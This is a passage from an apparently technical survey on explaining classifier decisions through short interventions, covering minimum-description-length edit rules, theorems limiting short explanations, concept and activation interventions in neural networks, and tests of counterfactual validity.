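For short interventions, we can restore some of the lost guarantees with a feasible amount of computation. To remove unnecessary edits from a change to five features, we need to test at most 30 smaller combinations of those edits. We can also find the shortest valid intervention by trying interventions in order of length. With 100 features of 16 values each, there are about 1.1 million ways to change one or two features. At 10,000 forms a second, a classifier could process them all in under two minutes. Testing every change to three features would take another 15 hours, and each further feature multiplies the time by several hundred.

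## Describing many decisions at once, and the limits on short explanations

An auditor checking a loan classifier may have thousands of refusals to review, too many to read even a short explanation for each. But a single edit, such as adding £5,000 to the stated income, may reverse many of them, and the auditor has to read that edit rule only once. The two-part code behind minimum description length (MDL) gives a way to choose which rules to report. The rules take the place of the hypothesis, and the refusals that no rule reverses are the data left to encode.

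### Choosing a set of edit rules

Suppose a bank has refused 100 applicants and each edit rule takes 20 bits to state. A rule covers an applicant if the classifier accepts her after the edit. Applicants not covered by any rule go on a list of exceptions, and naming one of 100 applicants takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits.

| Rules | Newly covered | Exceptions | Bits for rules | Bits for exceptions | Total |
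|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | 0 | 664 | 664 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 133 | 153 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 40 | 33 | 73 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 60 | 20 | 80 |

Two rules give the shortest total. The third takes 20 bits to state and removes only two exceptions, which saves 13 bits. At these code lengths, a rule has to cover at least four applicants not already covered to shorten the total.

This toy code gives every rule the same code length, however drastic the edit. It also doesn't record which rule works for which applicant, so the receiver needs the classifier to find out. Recording this at one bit per covered applicant would add 95 bits to the two-rule description, for a total of 168, and a single rule would then be better. Encoding all 95 assignments together would take only about 60 bits, because most applicants are assigned the same rule, and two rules would again be better.

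The most important omission is that the list of exceptions identifies people without explaining why they were refused. If each exception also needed its own 20-bit rule, it would take 26.6 bits. The third rule would then save 53 bits while adding 20, and even a rule that covered only one new applicant would shorten the total description. The number of rules the method reports therefore depends largely on how many bits each exception takes.

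### GALACTIC

*GALACTIC* (Fragkathoulas, Palpanas and colleagues, 2026) uses MDL to choose a small set of changes that together explain many outputs of a clustering algorithm. The algorithm sorts time series, which are lists of measurements at successive moments, such as heartbeat recordings, into groups without using labels. The aim is to find changes that would move a series into another group. Many clustering algorithms cannot place a changed series without being rerun, so *GALACTIC* trains a neural network to predict each series' group and explains the network's predictions instead.

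They tested the method on 30 datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection of labelled time series. They used the existing labels as the clusters instead of running a clustering algorithm, so in effect they explained an ordinary classifier. The classifier predicted the labels perfectly on some datasets but only 53% of the time on InlineSkate, where explanations of its predictions may reveal little about the actual groups.

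An intervention here is a *perturbation* δ, a list of numbers to add to the series, one for each time step. It covers a series if adding it makes the network predict a different group. For a set S of perturbations, the description length is

L(S) = Σ [bits(‖δ‖₀) + log₂‖δ‖₁] + (|cov(S)| + |S|) · p.

Here ‖δ‖₀ is the number of time steps that δ changes, and bits(‖δ‖₀) is the length of that number in a code for whole numbers. The total size of the changes is ‖δ‖₁, and |cov(S)| is the number of series that S covers. Each covered series needs a pointer to its perturbation, and each perturbation adds one more pointer. Each pointer takes p = 64 bits.

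Each series that S does not cover adds b* + 2p bits, where b* is the largest value of the expression in square brackets for any candidate perturbation. Adding a perturbation with a bracketed value of b takes b + p bits. Each newly covered series then needs one pointer instead of b* + 2p bits, which saves b* + p. Since b is never more than b*, covering a single new series is always enough to offset the bits the perturbation adds, as in the version of the toy code where every exception needs its own rule.

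Fragkathoulas and colleagues describe this objective as parameter-free and say the search stops when the penalty for adding a perturbation exceeds the benefit of its extra coverage. Their proof shows this cannot happen while some candidate would cover a series not yet covered. In practice, the size of the set often depends on μ, the maximum number of perturbations the user allows.

The formula is also not a true code length, because a receiver who knows how many time steps change, and by how much in total, still cannot reconstruct the perturbation. The formula can therefore assign a complicated perturbation fewer bits than a single pointer. It favours small changes to few time steps, but its bit counts are not comparable with those of a decodable code.

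The method finds a set in three steps:

1. Choose some typical and some unusual series from the group.
2. For each, use the gradient to find a small change that moves it to the next most probable group. The search may change only the segments that matter most to the network's accuracy. These changes become the candidates.
3. Add the candidate that shortens the total description most, and repeat until the set has μ members or no candidate shortens it further.

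The third step is a *greedy* search, which always takes the best next addition and never reconsiders earlier ones. Fragkathoulas and colleagues state that it achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible saving. They rely on a standard theorem, which requires that adding to the set never reduces the saving. But adding a perturbation that covers nothing new does reduce it, so the guarantee can fail.

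Suppose perturbation A covers series 1 and 2, B covers 3 and 4, and C covers 2 and 3. A and B both have the maximum cost b*, and C has a slightly lower cost. The greedy search takes C first. Adding A or B would then cover only one new series and save nothing, so the search stops with about half the saving A and B would have achieved together.

Such cases seem to be rare in practice. On all 30 datasets, the greedy search's coverage was within half a percentage point of an exhaustive search's. On a dataset of fish outlines, the greedy search took 19 seconds, compared with 99 minutes for the exhaustive search.

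The share of series covered ranged from 11% for FordB to 100% for Coffee. Fragkathoulas and colleagues also adapted GLOBE-CE, a method that tries many random directions of change and scales them up until they change the prediction. The greedy search covered more series than GLOBE-CE on 17 datasets and fewer on 13. On CricketZ, the greedy search changed fewer time steps on average (175, against 275 for GLOBE-CE) but covered only 29% of series, against 86%. The evidence supports the claim that the greedy search usually finds more concentrated changes, but not that it consistently explains more series.

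Even these changes can be long. On single heartbeats from the ECG200 dataset, the method succeeded 95% of the time and changed an average of 47 of the 96 time steps. An evolutionary search succeeded every time but changed all 96. The experiments did not test whether doctors find a change to half of a heartbeat easier to read than a change to all of it.

### Three different lengths

Research on explanation uses the term "description length" for at least three different quantities. The loan classifier, which accepts an applicant who is employed AND (male OR owns property), illustrates each.

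| Quantity | Example |
|---|---|
| Length of an intervention | "Change gender to male" reverses one woman's refusal |
| Length of a simpler model that imitates the classifier | "Accept everyone who is employed" gives the right decision for seven of the eight possible inputs |
| Length of an explanation plus the surprise that remains | "The rule joins employment to everything else with AND" accounts for the refusal of every unemployed applicant |

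A short intervention can change a classifier's output even when no short model imitates the classifier well, so results about one of these lengths don't automatically apply to the others.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, looks for ways to verify that a neural network will not behave dangerously in unforeseen situations. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* scores an explanation of a network's behaviour by adding two quantities, both in bits. The first is the surprise of the features the explanation points out, and the second is the surprise that remains in the behaviour once we know those features.

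The worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes-or-no inputs. It outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs, and the task is to explain why.

| What the explanation points out | Explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| the final gate is OR | 1 | 106.3 | 107.3 |
| also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.2 | 107.2 |
| also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

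Without an explanation, each TRUE output is as surprising as the result of a coin toss, which is one bit, so 256 of them total 256 bits. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its two inputs, so knowing that the final gate is OR reduces the surprise of each output to log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. The NOT gates make the two halves of the circuit tend to disagree, which raises the probability of TRUE from 75% to 78%. The last pattern is that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. The bottom half therefore always outputs the opposite of the top half, so the final OR gate always receives one TRUE input and outputs TRUE.

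Surprise accounting resembles MDL, but it is used to find which features of a given circuit make its behaviour unsurprising. If the data are the 256 inputs and their outputs, MDL would choose the hypothesis "always output TRUE", which describes the data very briefly but doesn't explain why this particular circuit behaves that way.

The explanation in the last row amounts to a proof, but ARC does not require one. A proof has to allow for every possible interaction between parts of a network. ARC assumes that parts are unrelated unless someone points out a connection, so its explanations can change when someone finds a new one.

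In a study supported by ARC, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small network to pick the largest of several numbers and proved lower bounds on its accuracy. Checking every input gave the tightest bound but the longest proof, while the statement that accuracy is at least 0% needs hardly any proof. Proofs that used the network's structure fell between the two. ARC expects this approach to become unworkable for large networks.

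The number of bits in the circuit example depends on a *reference class*, the set of circuits from which we imagine the given one was drawn at random. ARC's calculation assumes that each two-input gate is equally likely to be AND or OR, so noticing an OR gate takes one bit. If nine in ten gates were OR gates, noticing one would take 0.15 bits. If the class contained only circuits whose bottom half reverses the top half and whose final gate is OR, the output would not be surprising, and the best explanation would be empty. When ARC published the method in 2024, it had no settled way to choose the class or to combine several classes in one explanation, and codes for interventions have the same problem.

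A low total also doesn't mean that a person could read the explanation. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* considers the hope that an explanation never needs more parameters than the model it explains. GPT-3, a language model, has 175 billion parameters, so an explanation within that limit could still be far too long for anyone to read. The hope can also fail, as the Game of Life shows. The game is a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules, which take perhaps 200 bits to state. Explaining a regularity in the grid might require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells, which is longer than the rules.

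### Limits on simpler models that imitate a classifier

In April 2025, Rao published several theorems about how simple an explanation can be. Rao defines an explanation of a classifier f as another function g that approximates f and is simple enough for people to interpret. The complexity K(g) is the length of the shortest program that computes g, so it measures all of g rather than a change to an input.

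The main result, the *complexity gap theorem*, states that any explanation g that is simpler than f by more than a fixed constant must give a different output from f on at least one input. This follows almost directly from the definition of K. If g and f agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the short program for g would also compute f, and f could not be more complex than g.

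The gap theorem also doesn't establish how often the two functions differ. A short model could match a classifier on all but one of a billion inputs. Rao concludes that no regulation can require unrestricted AI capabilities, interpretable explanations and negligible error together. The theorem alone doesn't support this conclusion, because one error in a billion is negligible for most purposes.

Rao states a stronger result, that short explanations of random functions must often be wrong. A random function assigns yes or no to every string of n bits by coin toss, so writing it out takes 2^n bits. According to the theorem, almost any explanation shorter than this must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs.

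This is false as stated. For n = 20, the full list has about a million answers. A program that stored 90% of them and answered yes to the rest would be wrong on only about 5% of inputs. The proof multiplies the number of short programs by the probability that a given one matches the random function well, which establishes the conclusion only for programs shorter than about 18% of the full list, or 189,000 bits in this example. A classifier that has learned regularities from data is also not a random function, so the result doesn't show that trained classifiers lack short, accurate imitations.

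Rao also argues that local explanations can be much shorter than global ones. The theorem applies to functions whose output changes by at most L per unit of distance. Rao claims that about log(Lr/δ) bits are enough to approximate the output to within δ in the region within distance r of an input, however many features the input has.

The proof works when r is at most δ/L, because the output then changes by at most δ across the neighbourhood and one number can approximate it. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao divides the space into small regions and approximates the output by one number in each. There are about (Lr/δ)^d regions for d features, and the proof doesn't count the storage needed for their numbers. With ten features and a neighbourhood ten times wider than δ/L, there could be ten billion regions.

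The valid part of the theorem helps little with counterfactuals. Suppose an applicant's loan score is 0.3, the threshold is 0.5 and δ is 0.05. Inside the small neighbourhood, the explanation is that the score stays close to 0.3. This is accurate and short, but any edit that gets the applicant a loan lies outside the neighbourhood.

The gap theorem does not prevent short counterfactual explanations either, because they are not approximations of the classifier. "If her form said male, the classifier would accept her" describes the output for one changed input. It can be exactly true, and equally short, for a classifier of any complexity. The limit does apply to a set of these statements large enough to determine the label of every possible input. Such a set would completely describe the classifier, so it could not be shorter than K(f) by more than a constant. The two rules that cover 95 of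 the bank's 100 refused applicants avoid this limit because they don't determine the decisions on most other possible forms.

### Limits on completely faithful explanations

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, published a related theorem in May. They consider systems that give each possible output y a probability Q(y|x) for an input x. An explanation of the system's behaviour on x is *completely faithful* if a fixed program can calculate all these probabilities from it to any precision. If ℓ is the length of the explanation in bits, then

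−log₂ Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c.

C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and the constant c does not depend on the system, the input or the output.

The proof uses a two-part code. A sender first transmits the explanation, from which the receiver can calculate the probabilities, and then transmits y in a code based on those probabilities, which takes about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits. Together the two messages give a program that produces y from x, so their combined length cannot be less than that of the shortest such program. The remaining terms account for the extra bits needed to separate the messages and run the decoder.

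Suppose a system can recite a long poem from its title, and no program shorter than 100,000 bits can produce the poem from the title. If the system gives the poem a probability of 1/2, the first term is only 1 bit. A completely faithful explanation of the system's behaviour on that title must therefore be nearly 100,000 bits long, apart from the constant and the logarithmic term, so in effect it has to contain the poem.

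The theorem requires a long explanation only when the right output is complex and the system still predicts it well. A list of 100,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly has no short program, but even the best possible predictor gives it a probability of only 2^−100,000. The first term is then already 100,000 bits, so the explanation can be as short as "toss a fair coin".

Suzuki and Wang conclude that four things cannot all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation that people can interpret, and complete faithfulness. They hold that an explanation must be short for people to interpret it, because people can read only so much. A list of a network's parameters is completely faithful, but the list for a fairly small language model, with seven billion parameters of 8 bits each, is 56 billion bits long. They estimate that someone who never stopped reading would get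 through about 4 billion bits a year.

The theorem applies to single inputs, but it places almost no limit on explanations of single classifications. A loan classifier has two possible outputs, and a very short program can print either "accept" or "refuse", so C(y|x) is never more than a small constant and the inequality can hold even if the explanation is empty. An explanation can also be completely faithful in this sense without explaining very much. "She has a 95% chance of refusal" gives the classifier's probabilities for one applicant but not what would change them.

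The inequality can become informative again when the output is a long list of decisions. Suppose a classifier processes 10,000 forms together, and no program shorter than 3,000 bits can produce the correct decisions from the forms. If the classifier's probabilities let a sender encode those decisions in 1,000 bits, a completely faithful explanation of the probabilities needs roughly 2,000 bits, ignoring the constant and the logarithmic term. The constant could still be large enough to make this bound useless.

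Suzuki and Wang classify counterfactual explanations as partial descriptions of a system's behaviour, so their theorem does not rule out short explanations of this kind. They recommend explaining the behaviour that matters for a particular use instead of aiming for complete faithfulness. A few edit rules that cover most of a bank's refusals would fit that recommendation, provided the bank also reports how many refusals the rules leave unexplained.

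## Interventions on concepts and on internal states

Many methods look for variables in which a meaningful change has a short description, because the same change can be long when written in pixels or words. Darkening a dog's fur in a photograph changes thousands of pixels, and listing their new values takes tens of thousands of bits. Making a film review more sarcastic can mean replacing most of its words. But if the sender and receiver share a program that draws dogs from eight settings, one of which controls fur colour, naming that setting takes 3 bits and giving it a new value takes perhaps 8, or 11 bits in total. Some methods get such variables from a separate model that generates or edits inputs, while others use the numbers that the classifier itself computes on the way to its output.

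### Learning the factors behind a decision

O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, trained a generative model to explain one classifier. The model's latent variables, or factors, are independent of one another. Some, called causal factors and written α, should affect the classifier's output. The others only help make the images realistic.

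Their simplest case is a classifier that detects the colour of coloured shapes. Suppose that half the shapes are red and half blue, that half are squares and half circles, and that colour and shape are unrelated. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The generator draws a shape from α and one other factor.
2. The classifier gives a probability for each colour.
3. The training procedure estimates the *mutual information* I(α; Y), which is the average number of bits by which knowing α reduces the uncertainty about the output Y.
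4. It adjusts the generator to increase I(α; Y) while keeping the images realistic.

If α controls colour and the classifier is always certain, knowing α reduces the uncertainty about the output from 1 bit to 0, so I(α; Y) is 1 bit. If the classifier gives the right colour a probability of only 90%, I(α; Y) is still 0.53 bits. If α controls shape, knowing it doesn't reduce the uncertainty, so I(α; Y) is 0. Training therefore makes α control colour and the other factor control shape.

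Mutual information usually measures only correlation, but here it also measures causal influence, because the factors are independent and nothing else affects both α and the output. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that it equals the value we would get by intervening on α.

The full objective is to maximise

I(α; Y) + λ · D(generated images, real images),

where D is larger when the generated images are more like the real ones. Without D, α could control any pattern that changes the output, including an adversarial one. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues give the example of telling a loan applicant that he would have succeeded with a negative number of late payments.

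The weight λ also affects whether the factors are distinct. One test classifier outputs yes only when two separate scores are both high. With a small λ, training made both causal factors raise the two scores together, because that changes the output most. With a larger λ, the factors differed more and represented the data better.

On images of handwritten 3s and 8s, varying the one causal factor turned one digit into the other, while varying the seven other factors changed features such as thickness and slant. On images of T-shirts, dresses and coats, randomising a causal factor made the classifier much less accurate, while randomising any other factor barely affected its accuracy. The method needs no labelled concepts, but this leaves its factors without names, so someone has to look at a row of images and decide what α changes.

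### Switching concepts on and off

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' factors vary continuously and belong to a model of the images. Gat, Lorberbom and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Space Explanation by Intervention*, instead learned on-off concepts from a late hidden layer of the classifier. A network compresses the layer's numbers into a code of n zeros and ones, one per concept, and reconstructs them from the code. Flipping digits in the code changes the reconstructed layer, which the rest of the classifier turns into a new output. Stating which of the n concepts to flip takes at most n bits.

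In a test on photographs of celebrities, flipping the code reversed the classifier's answer for 98.9% of images when the label was "smiling", 97.1% for "attractive" and 92.1% for "big lips". The code therefore contains what the last part of the classifier uses, but each switch may not correspond to a concept a person would recognise.

Gat and colleagues showed what had changed by training another network to draw a face from the reconstructed layer. For the smiling classifier, flipping the code also changed the apparent gender of the face. They checked whether this reflected the classifier by training two versions of it, one on data where most smiling people were women and one on data where most were men. The faces drawn for "smiling" looked female for the first version and male for the second.

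The drawing network could still rely on different information from the classifier. A penalty during training reduced this problem, raising a measure of overlap in the information the two networks used from 0.37–0.51 to 0.80–0.85. A drawn face is still weaker evidence than the classifier's output on a real photograph with one property changed, which Gat and colleagues also tested. In one photograph, changing the person's apparent gender raised the smiling score from 0.05 to 0.58, but they show only a few such examples, and an image editor may also change the mouth.

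### Changing a property by degrees

Switching a concept on or off can show that it matters, but not how the output changes in between. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2026), Penzel and Denzler vary a named property in small steps. They give an image-editing model an instruction, such as to darken a dog's fur. At each denoising step, the model predicts what noise to remove from the image, once with the instruction and once without it. A number called the guidance scale multiplies the difference between the two predictions. Raising this number from 1 to 15 produces a series of images with gradually darker fur.

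The classifier then processes every image in the series. Its sensitivity to the property is the average steepness of its output f, ignoring the sign:

(1/n) Σ |∇f(I_x)|, summed over the n settings x,

where I_x is the image at setting x. A score of 0.01 means that the output moves by about one percentage point per step.

Ignoring the sign matters when an effect reverses. Penzel and Denzler imagine a young person whose hair goes from brown to grey to white. An age classifier might predict "older" for grey hair but "young" again for white, because some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only brown with white would show no effect. Random fluctuations can also produce a high score, so Penzel and Denzler shuffle the order of the outputs 10,000 times and check whether the real order scores higher than nearly all the shuffled ones.

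Three classifiers were trained to distinguish cats from dogs: one on ordinary data, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. The table gives their results for one photograph of a light-furred dog.

| Training data | Fur colour score | Background score | Did darkening the fur change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.0099 | 0.00060 | no |
| dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | 0.00006 | yes |
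| light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | 0.00013 | yes |

Fur colour mattered far more than the background for all three classifiers. The ordinary classifier's score for fur was almost as high as those of the biased ones, but only the biased classifiers' decisions changed. The score measures how much the output changes, so reports need to include the decision as well. All six effects were statistically significant, even the smallest, so significance is little guide to importance. The difference between the ordinary and biased classifiers was clearer when averaged over all dark-furred cats in the test set, at 0.0015 for the ordinary classifier and 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased ones.

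Penzel and Denzler also used the score to predict whether an edit would change a classifier's answer. For the two biased classifiers, its predictions were correct 84% and 82% of the time, while the best of six methods that highlight important image regions reached 68% and 67%. The comparison gives their score an advantage because it is calculated from the classifier's outputs on the edited images, while the other methods' predictions were based on differences between two heat maps.

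The method also detected a known bias in medical images, where coloured patches often appear next to harmless moles. Four classifiers trained on data with this bias scored between 0.002 and 0.005 when a patch gradually appeared beside a melanoma, while unbiased versions scored below 0.001. For one biased network, adding the patch changed the average prediction from melanoma to harmless.

A series of edits takes only a few more bits to describe than a single edit, and it partly addresses White and d'Avila Garcez's objection that one can learn little about a curve from two points. But someone has to think of the property first, and the editor sometimes changes the wrong thing, though people can see such mistakes in the images.

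### Scaling a network's activations

A neural network computes its output in layers, and the numbers each layer passes on are its *activations*. An intervention can set these activations directly, without changing the input. Most research on such interventions studies language models, which we can treat as classifiers whose labels are the possible next words.

Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, used prompts such as one that falsely states that Paris is the capital of Germany and then asks for the capital. The two candidate answers are "Berlin" and "Paris". The model has a list of activations at each layer for each word of the prompt. The intervention multiplies every activation in a list by 1 + sa, where a is a number learned for that layer and word. Setting s to 1 should favour the correct answer, and setting it to −1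 should favour the wrong one.

Training maximises E + λ_F F + λ_M M, where each term is at most zero:

- *Effectiveness*, E, is negative unless the intended answer leads the other by a margin m, for both values of s.
- *Faithfulness*, F, penalises changes to the model's probabilities for all words. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how many extra bits it takes to encode words from one distribution with a code designed for another.
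- *Minimality*, M, is minus the L1 size of the list of learned numbers a.

The faithfulness term is meant to discourage changes to unrelated words, but its formula also includes the two answers, so it penalises part of the change that the effectiveness term rewards. As a result, no single setting is best on every term. Stoehr and colleagues tried many values of λ_F, λ_M and m and, taking two terms at a time, plotted the settings that no other setting beat on both. They compared scaling with *steering vectors*, which add a list of learned numbers at each location. Each method supplied about half of the points on the curve for effectiveness and faithfulness, but scaling supplied about 85% on the curve for effectiveness and minimality.

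Scaling also requires learning far fewer numbers. For a 19-word prompt and a model with 48 layers, it requires 912, while steering vectors of length 1,600 require 1,459,200. If only five of the 912 are nonzero and each takes 8 bits, describing the intervention takes about 92 bits: 10 for their count, 42 for their positions and 40 for their values.

Scaling was the shorter intervention but was less effective than steering vectors. In one comparison on new prompts about capitals, scaling scored −1.57 and steering vectors scored −0.12, where 0 is perfect. But when Stoehr and colleagues trained the steering vectors five times on the same prompt, the vectors pointed in different directions each time, so no single set of directions explained the behaviour. All these experiments used artificial tasks and models with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

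A short list of locations is also not the same as a short description of what the network does there. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) makes this point about its own method, which looks for short descriptions of the parameters that matter for an output. The paper calls the length of these descriptions a proxy for the length of a description of the computation.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

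Researchers often take a larger change in output as stronger evidence that they have found where a network stores a concept. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, challenged this inference. One of their examples is a language model that reads a film review and completes a sentence with "great" or "terrible". They compare interventions as follows:

1. Run the model on a positive and a negative review. The difference in the log odds of "terrible" over "great" is the total effect, T.
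2. Run it on the positive review again, but at one location replace the whole state with the state from the negative review. This is *whole-state patching*, and it involves no training.
3. Repeat step 2, but copy only the part of the state that lies along one direction d.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) trains d so that the patched model gives the other review's answer. At the last state before the output, whole-state patching has an effect of exactly T, because the model computes its answer from that state alone. DAS often has a larger effect there, even though it copies only part of that state.

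Let Δ be the difference between the two states and w the gradient of the log odds. To a first approximation, moving the state by v changes the log odds by w·v. Copying the whole state therefore has an effect of w·Δ, and copying only the part along a unit vector d has an effect of (w·d)(d·Δ). If we split the state into perpendicular parts, their effects add up to the effect of the whole. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the other parts has the opposite sign.

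Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The states for the two reviews differ only in the first number, but the output depends equally on both numbers. Copying the whole state has an effect of 1. If d points halfway between Δ and w, it is about (0.92, 0.38). Copying only the part along d moves the state by (0.854, 0.354) and has an effect of 1.207, while the part at right angles to d has an effect of −0.207. The extra 0.207 arises because copying the part along d changes the second number, which is the same for both reviews.

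If the angle between Δ and w is θ, the effect of one direction can be at most ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of the whole state. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was about 80°, so the limit is roughly 3.3 times the effect of the whole state.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the last state, DAS trained with the usual cross-entropy loss had an effect larger than T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its median effect ranged from 1.64T to 3.00T across models. When they trained DAS from the same starting directions with a squared error that penalised any effect above or below T, its effect was typically within about 3% of T. Most of the excess therefore came from the training objective, although it also required a network in which the effect of a part could exceed that of the whole. Within model families,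 the excess was larger in the largest models.

Earlier in the network, copying the state at one location usually produces only part of T, because the output also depends on other locations. In six smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At one verb in the film review, whole-state patching had an effect of 0.09T and DAS 0.86T. Nearly all of this difference disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz held the model's attention fixed, which determines how much each position takes from the others. DAS also had an effect, mostly a small one, at 4,300 locations where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect.

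They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole state alongside every learned effect. A learned effect can mislead even when it is no larger than the whole-state effect. In an earlier toy network they discuss, a direction that combined an irrelevant part of the state with a normally inactive part had exactly the same effect as patching the whole state.

### What a reward for output change selects

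This result applies directly to the objective J(i) = L(i) − β log₂ P(target | i(x)), whose output term is the cross-entropy loss that inflated the effects of DAS. The length term doesn't help, because every direction in a state of 896 numbers takes 14,336 bits at 16 bits per number. The direction that best matches the network's own behaviour therefore has the same length as the one with the most inflated effect.

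A better objective targets a particular effect instead of the largest one. Wachter and colleagues' squared error does this for classifier scores, and Stoehr and colleagues' effectiveness term stops rewarding a larger lead once it reaches the margin. The choice of target also matters. Inside the network, a squared error with T as its target still produced effects well above those of whole-state patching, because most locations contribute only part of T. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead used the effect of whole-state patching at the same location as the target, the learned effect was close to that value.

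If copying part of a state changes the answer to "terrible", the counterfactual is true despite the excess. But the excess undermines the further claim that the network normally uses this part to reach its answer. An auditor who wants to know why a model gave an output needs that further claim, though an engineer who only wants to control the model may not.

### The cost of a learned vocabulary

"Set factor 3 to high" is a short instruction only for someone who already has the model that defines factor 3. The same is true of instructions that refer to directions in a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each internal state as a combination of a few of them. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, consider a dictionary of 25,000 directions for GPT-2, a language model whose states have 768 numbers. Naming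 one direction takes about 15 bits, while specifying the dictionary takes about 154 million bits at 8 bits per number.

A dictionary can shorten the total description if it is used for enough states. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that a typical state uses 65 directions and takes 1,405 bits to describe, compared with 5,376 bits for listing all 768 numbers. This saves 3,971 bits per state, so after about 39,000 states the total saving exceeds the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself, although the shorter description loses some detail. If we use the dictionary to explain only one decision, the total description is longer than listing the numbers.

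The argument for including the dictionary in L(i) is that otherwise anyone can shorten an explanation by adding it to the vocabulary. A dictionary with a separate entry for every possible input would need only one entry per state. This is inefficient even before we count the dictionary, because naming one entry takes about 2,000 bits if the inputs are all possible 128-word texts in GPT-2's vocabulary. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give a total of 13,993 because they multiply by the 7 bits for the entry's strength, although their formula adds them.) On handwritten digits, their widest dictionaries learned entries that looked like whole memorised digits, while the dictionary with the shortest descriptions learned reusable pen strokes.

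Several methods already charge for vocabulary:

- *Recursive Concept Evolution for Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a concept to its library only if the concept reduces the model's loss by more than a penalty for its complexity.
- *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) has separate penalties for the remaining error, for the entries each example uses and for bringing an entry into use at all.
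- Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, divide the length of the dictionary by the number of states it describes and add the result to the length of each description.

In Fel and colleagues' count, description length also depends on the form of the vocabulary. They group directions into blocks, so one entry can represent a concept that varies in several ways, such as the orientation of a curve. If each block contains four directions, choosing 8 blocks from 1,000 takes 64 bits, while choosing the same 32 directions individually from 4,000 takes 265 bits. For the image model DINOv3, Fel and colleagues found the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four directions.

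The argument for treating vocabulary as shared background is that every explanation relies on what its recipient already knows. When we measure the length of "make the fur darker", for example, we don't add the length of an English dictionary. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) accepts that an explanation's complexity depends on the goals, prior knowledge and abilities of the person interpreting it. Also, an auditor who reads a thousand explanations has to learn their vocabulary only once.

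This argument is convincing when the vocabulary existed before the explanation and the recipient understands it. Fur colour meets both conditions, but O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' causal factors meet neither, because training fits them to the classifier and they have no names. However, a vocabulary fixed in advance can fit the data less well. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) illustrates this on handwritten digits, where a dictionary built from formulas had over twelve times as many entries as a learned one but almost twice the reconstruction error.

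For learned vocabulary, a fair compromise is to count only the entries an explanation uses, and to divide the bits for each entry among all the explanations that use it. One direction in GPT-2 takes 6,144 bits at 8 bits per number. If only one explanation uses that direction, its description length includes all 6,144 bits, but if a thousand use it, each includes only about 6.

Even then, the count covers only what a computer needs to carry out the intervention. A person also needs a reliable label, and the count is the same whether the label is right or wrong. People or language models have to label the entries of a sparse autoencoder after training, as Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues point out in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024). When they strengthened entries for simple topics such as coffee or chess in four language models, the text did not always turn to the intended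 topic. Methods that took their vocabulary directly from the model's own list of words worked better, and Bhalla and colleagues think a likely reason is that some of the learned entries were labelled wrongly.

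## Testing an explanation against the classifier

An explanation can be wrong about the classifier even if its intervention has a short description and a sensible label. Running the classifier can reveal many such errors without asking people to judge the explanation. But each test checks something different, so an explanation can pass several and still mislead.

### Validity and excess distance

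We test validity by running the classifier on the changed input and checking whether it gives the stated output. If the classifier is a language model, it has to make the new prediction in a fresh conversation, because seeing its earlier answer could influence it. Passing this test shows little more than that the counterfactual is true. For example, replacing a refused applicant's form with an accepted applicant's form passes, and so does an adversarial perturbation.

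A correct reason for a decision can fail the test. The loan classifier refuses an unemployed woman without property on two separate grounds: she has no job, and she is a woman without property. It is accurate to tell her that the bank refuses unemployed applicants, but if she found a job, the bank would still refuse her. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied simplified versions of seven real rule systems for software permissions and US benefits. In six of them, no single reason was enough to act on in at least 95% of the refusals that had two or more separate reasons. (These figures count every possible application once, so they are not rates among real applicants.)

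Excess distance is the distance from the original input to a valid counterfactual, minus the distance from the original input to the nearest input that gets the target label. The same subtraction works for description lengths in bits. An excess of zero shows that no smaller change, under the chosen measure, would have produced the target label. Other changes of the same size may also work, as with the changes of gender and ownership for the employed woman without property.

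To calculate the excess, we need the true minimum, which is usually too hard to find for a large classifier with many features. We can find it if the number of possible inputs is small.

### Language models explaining their own answers

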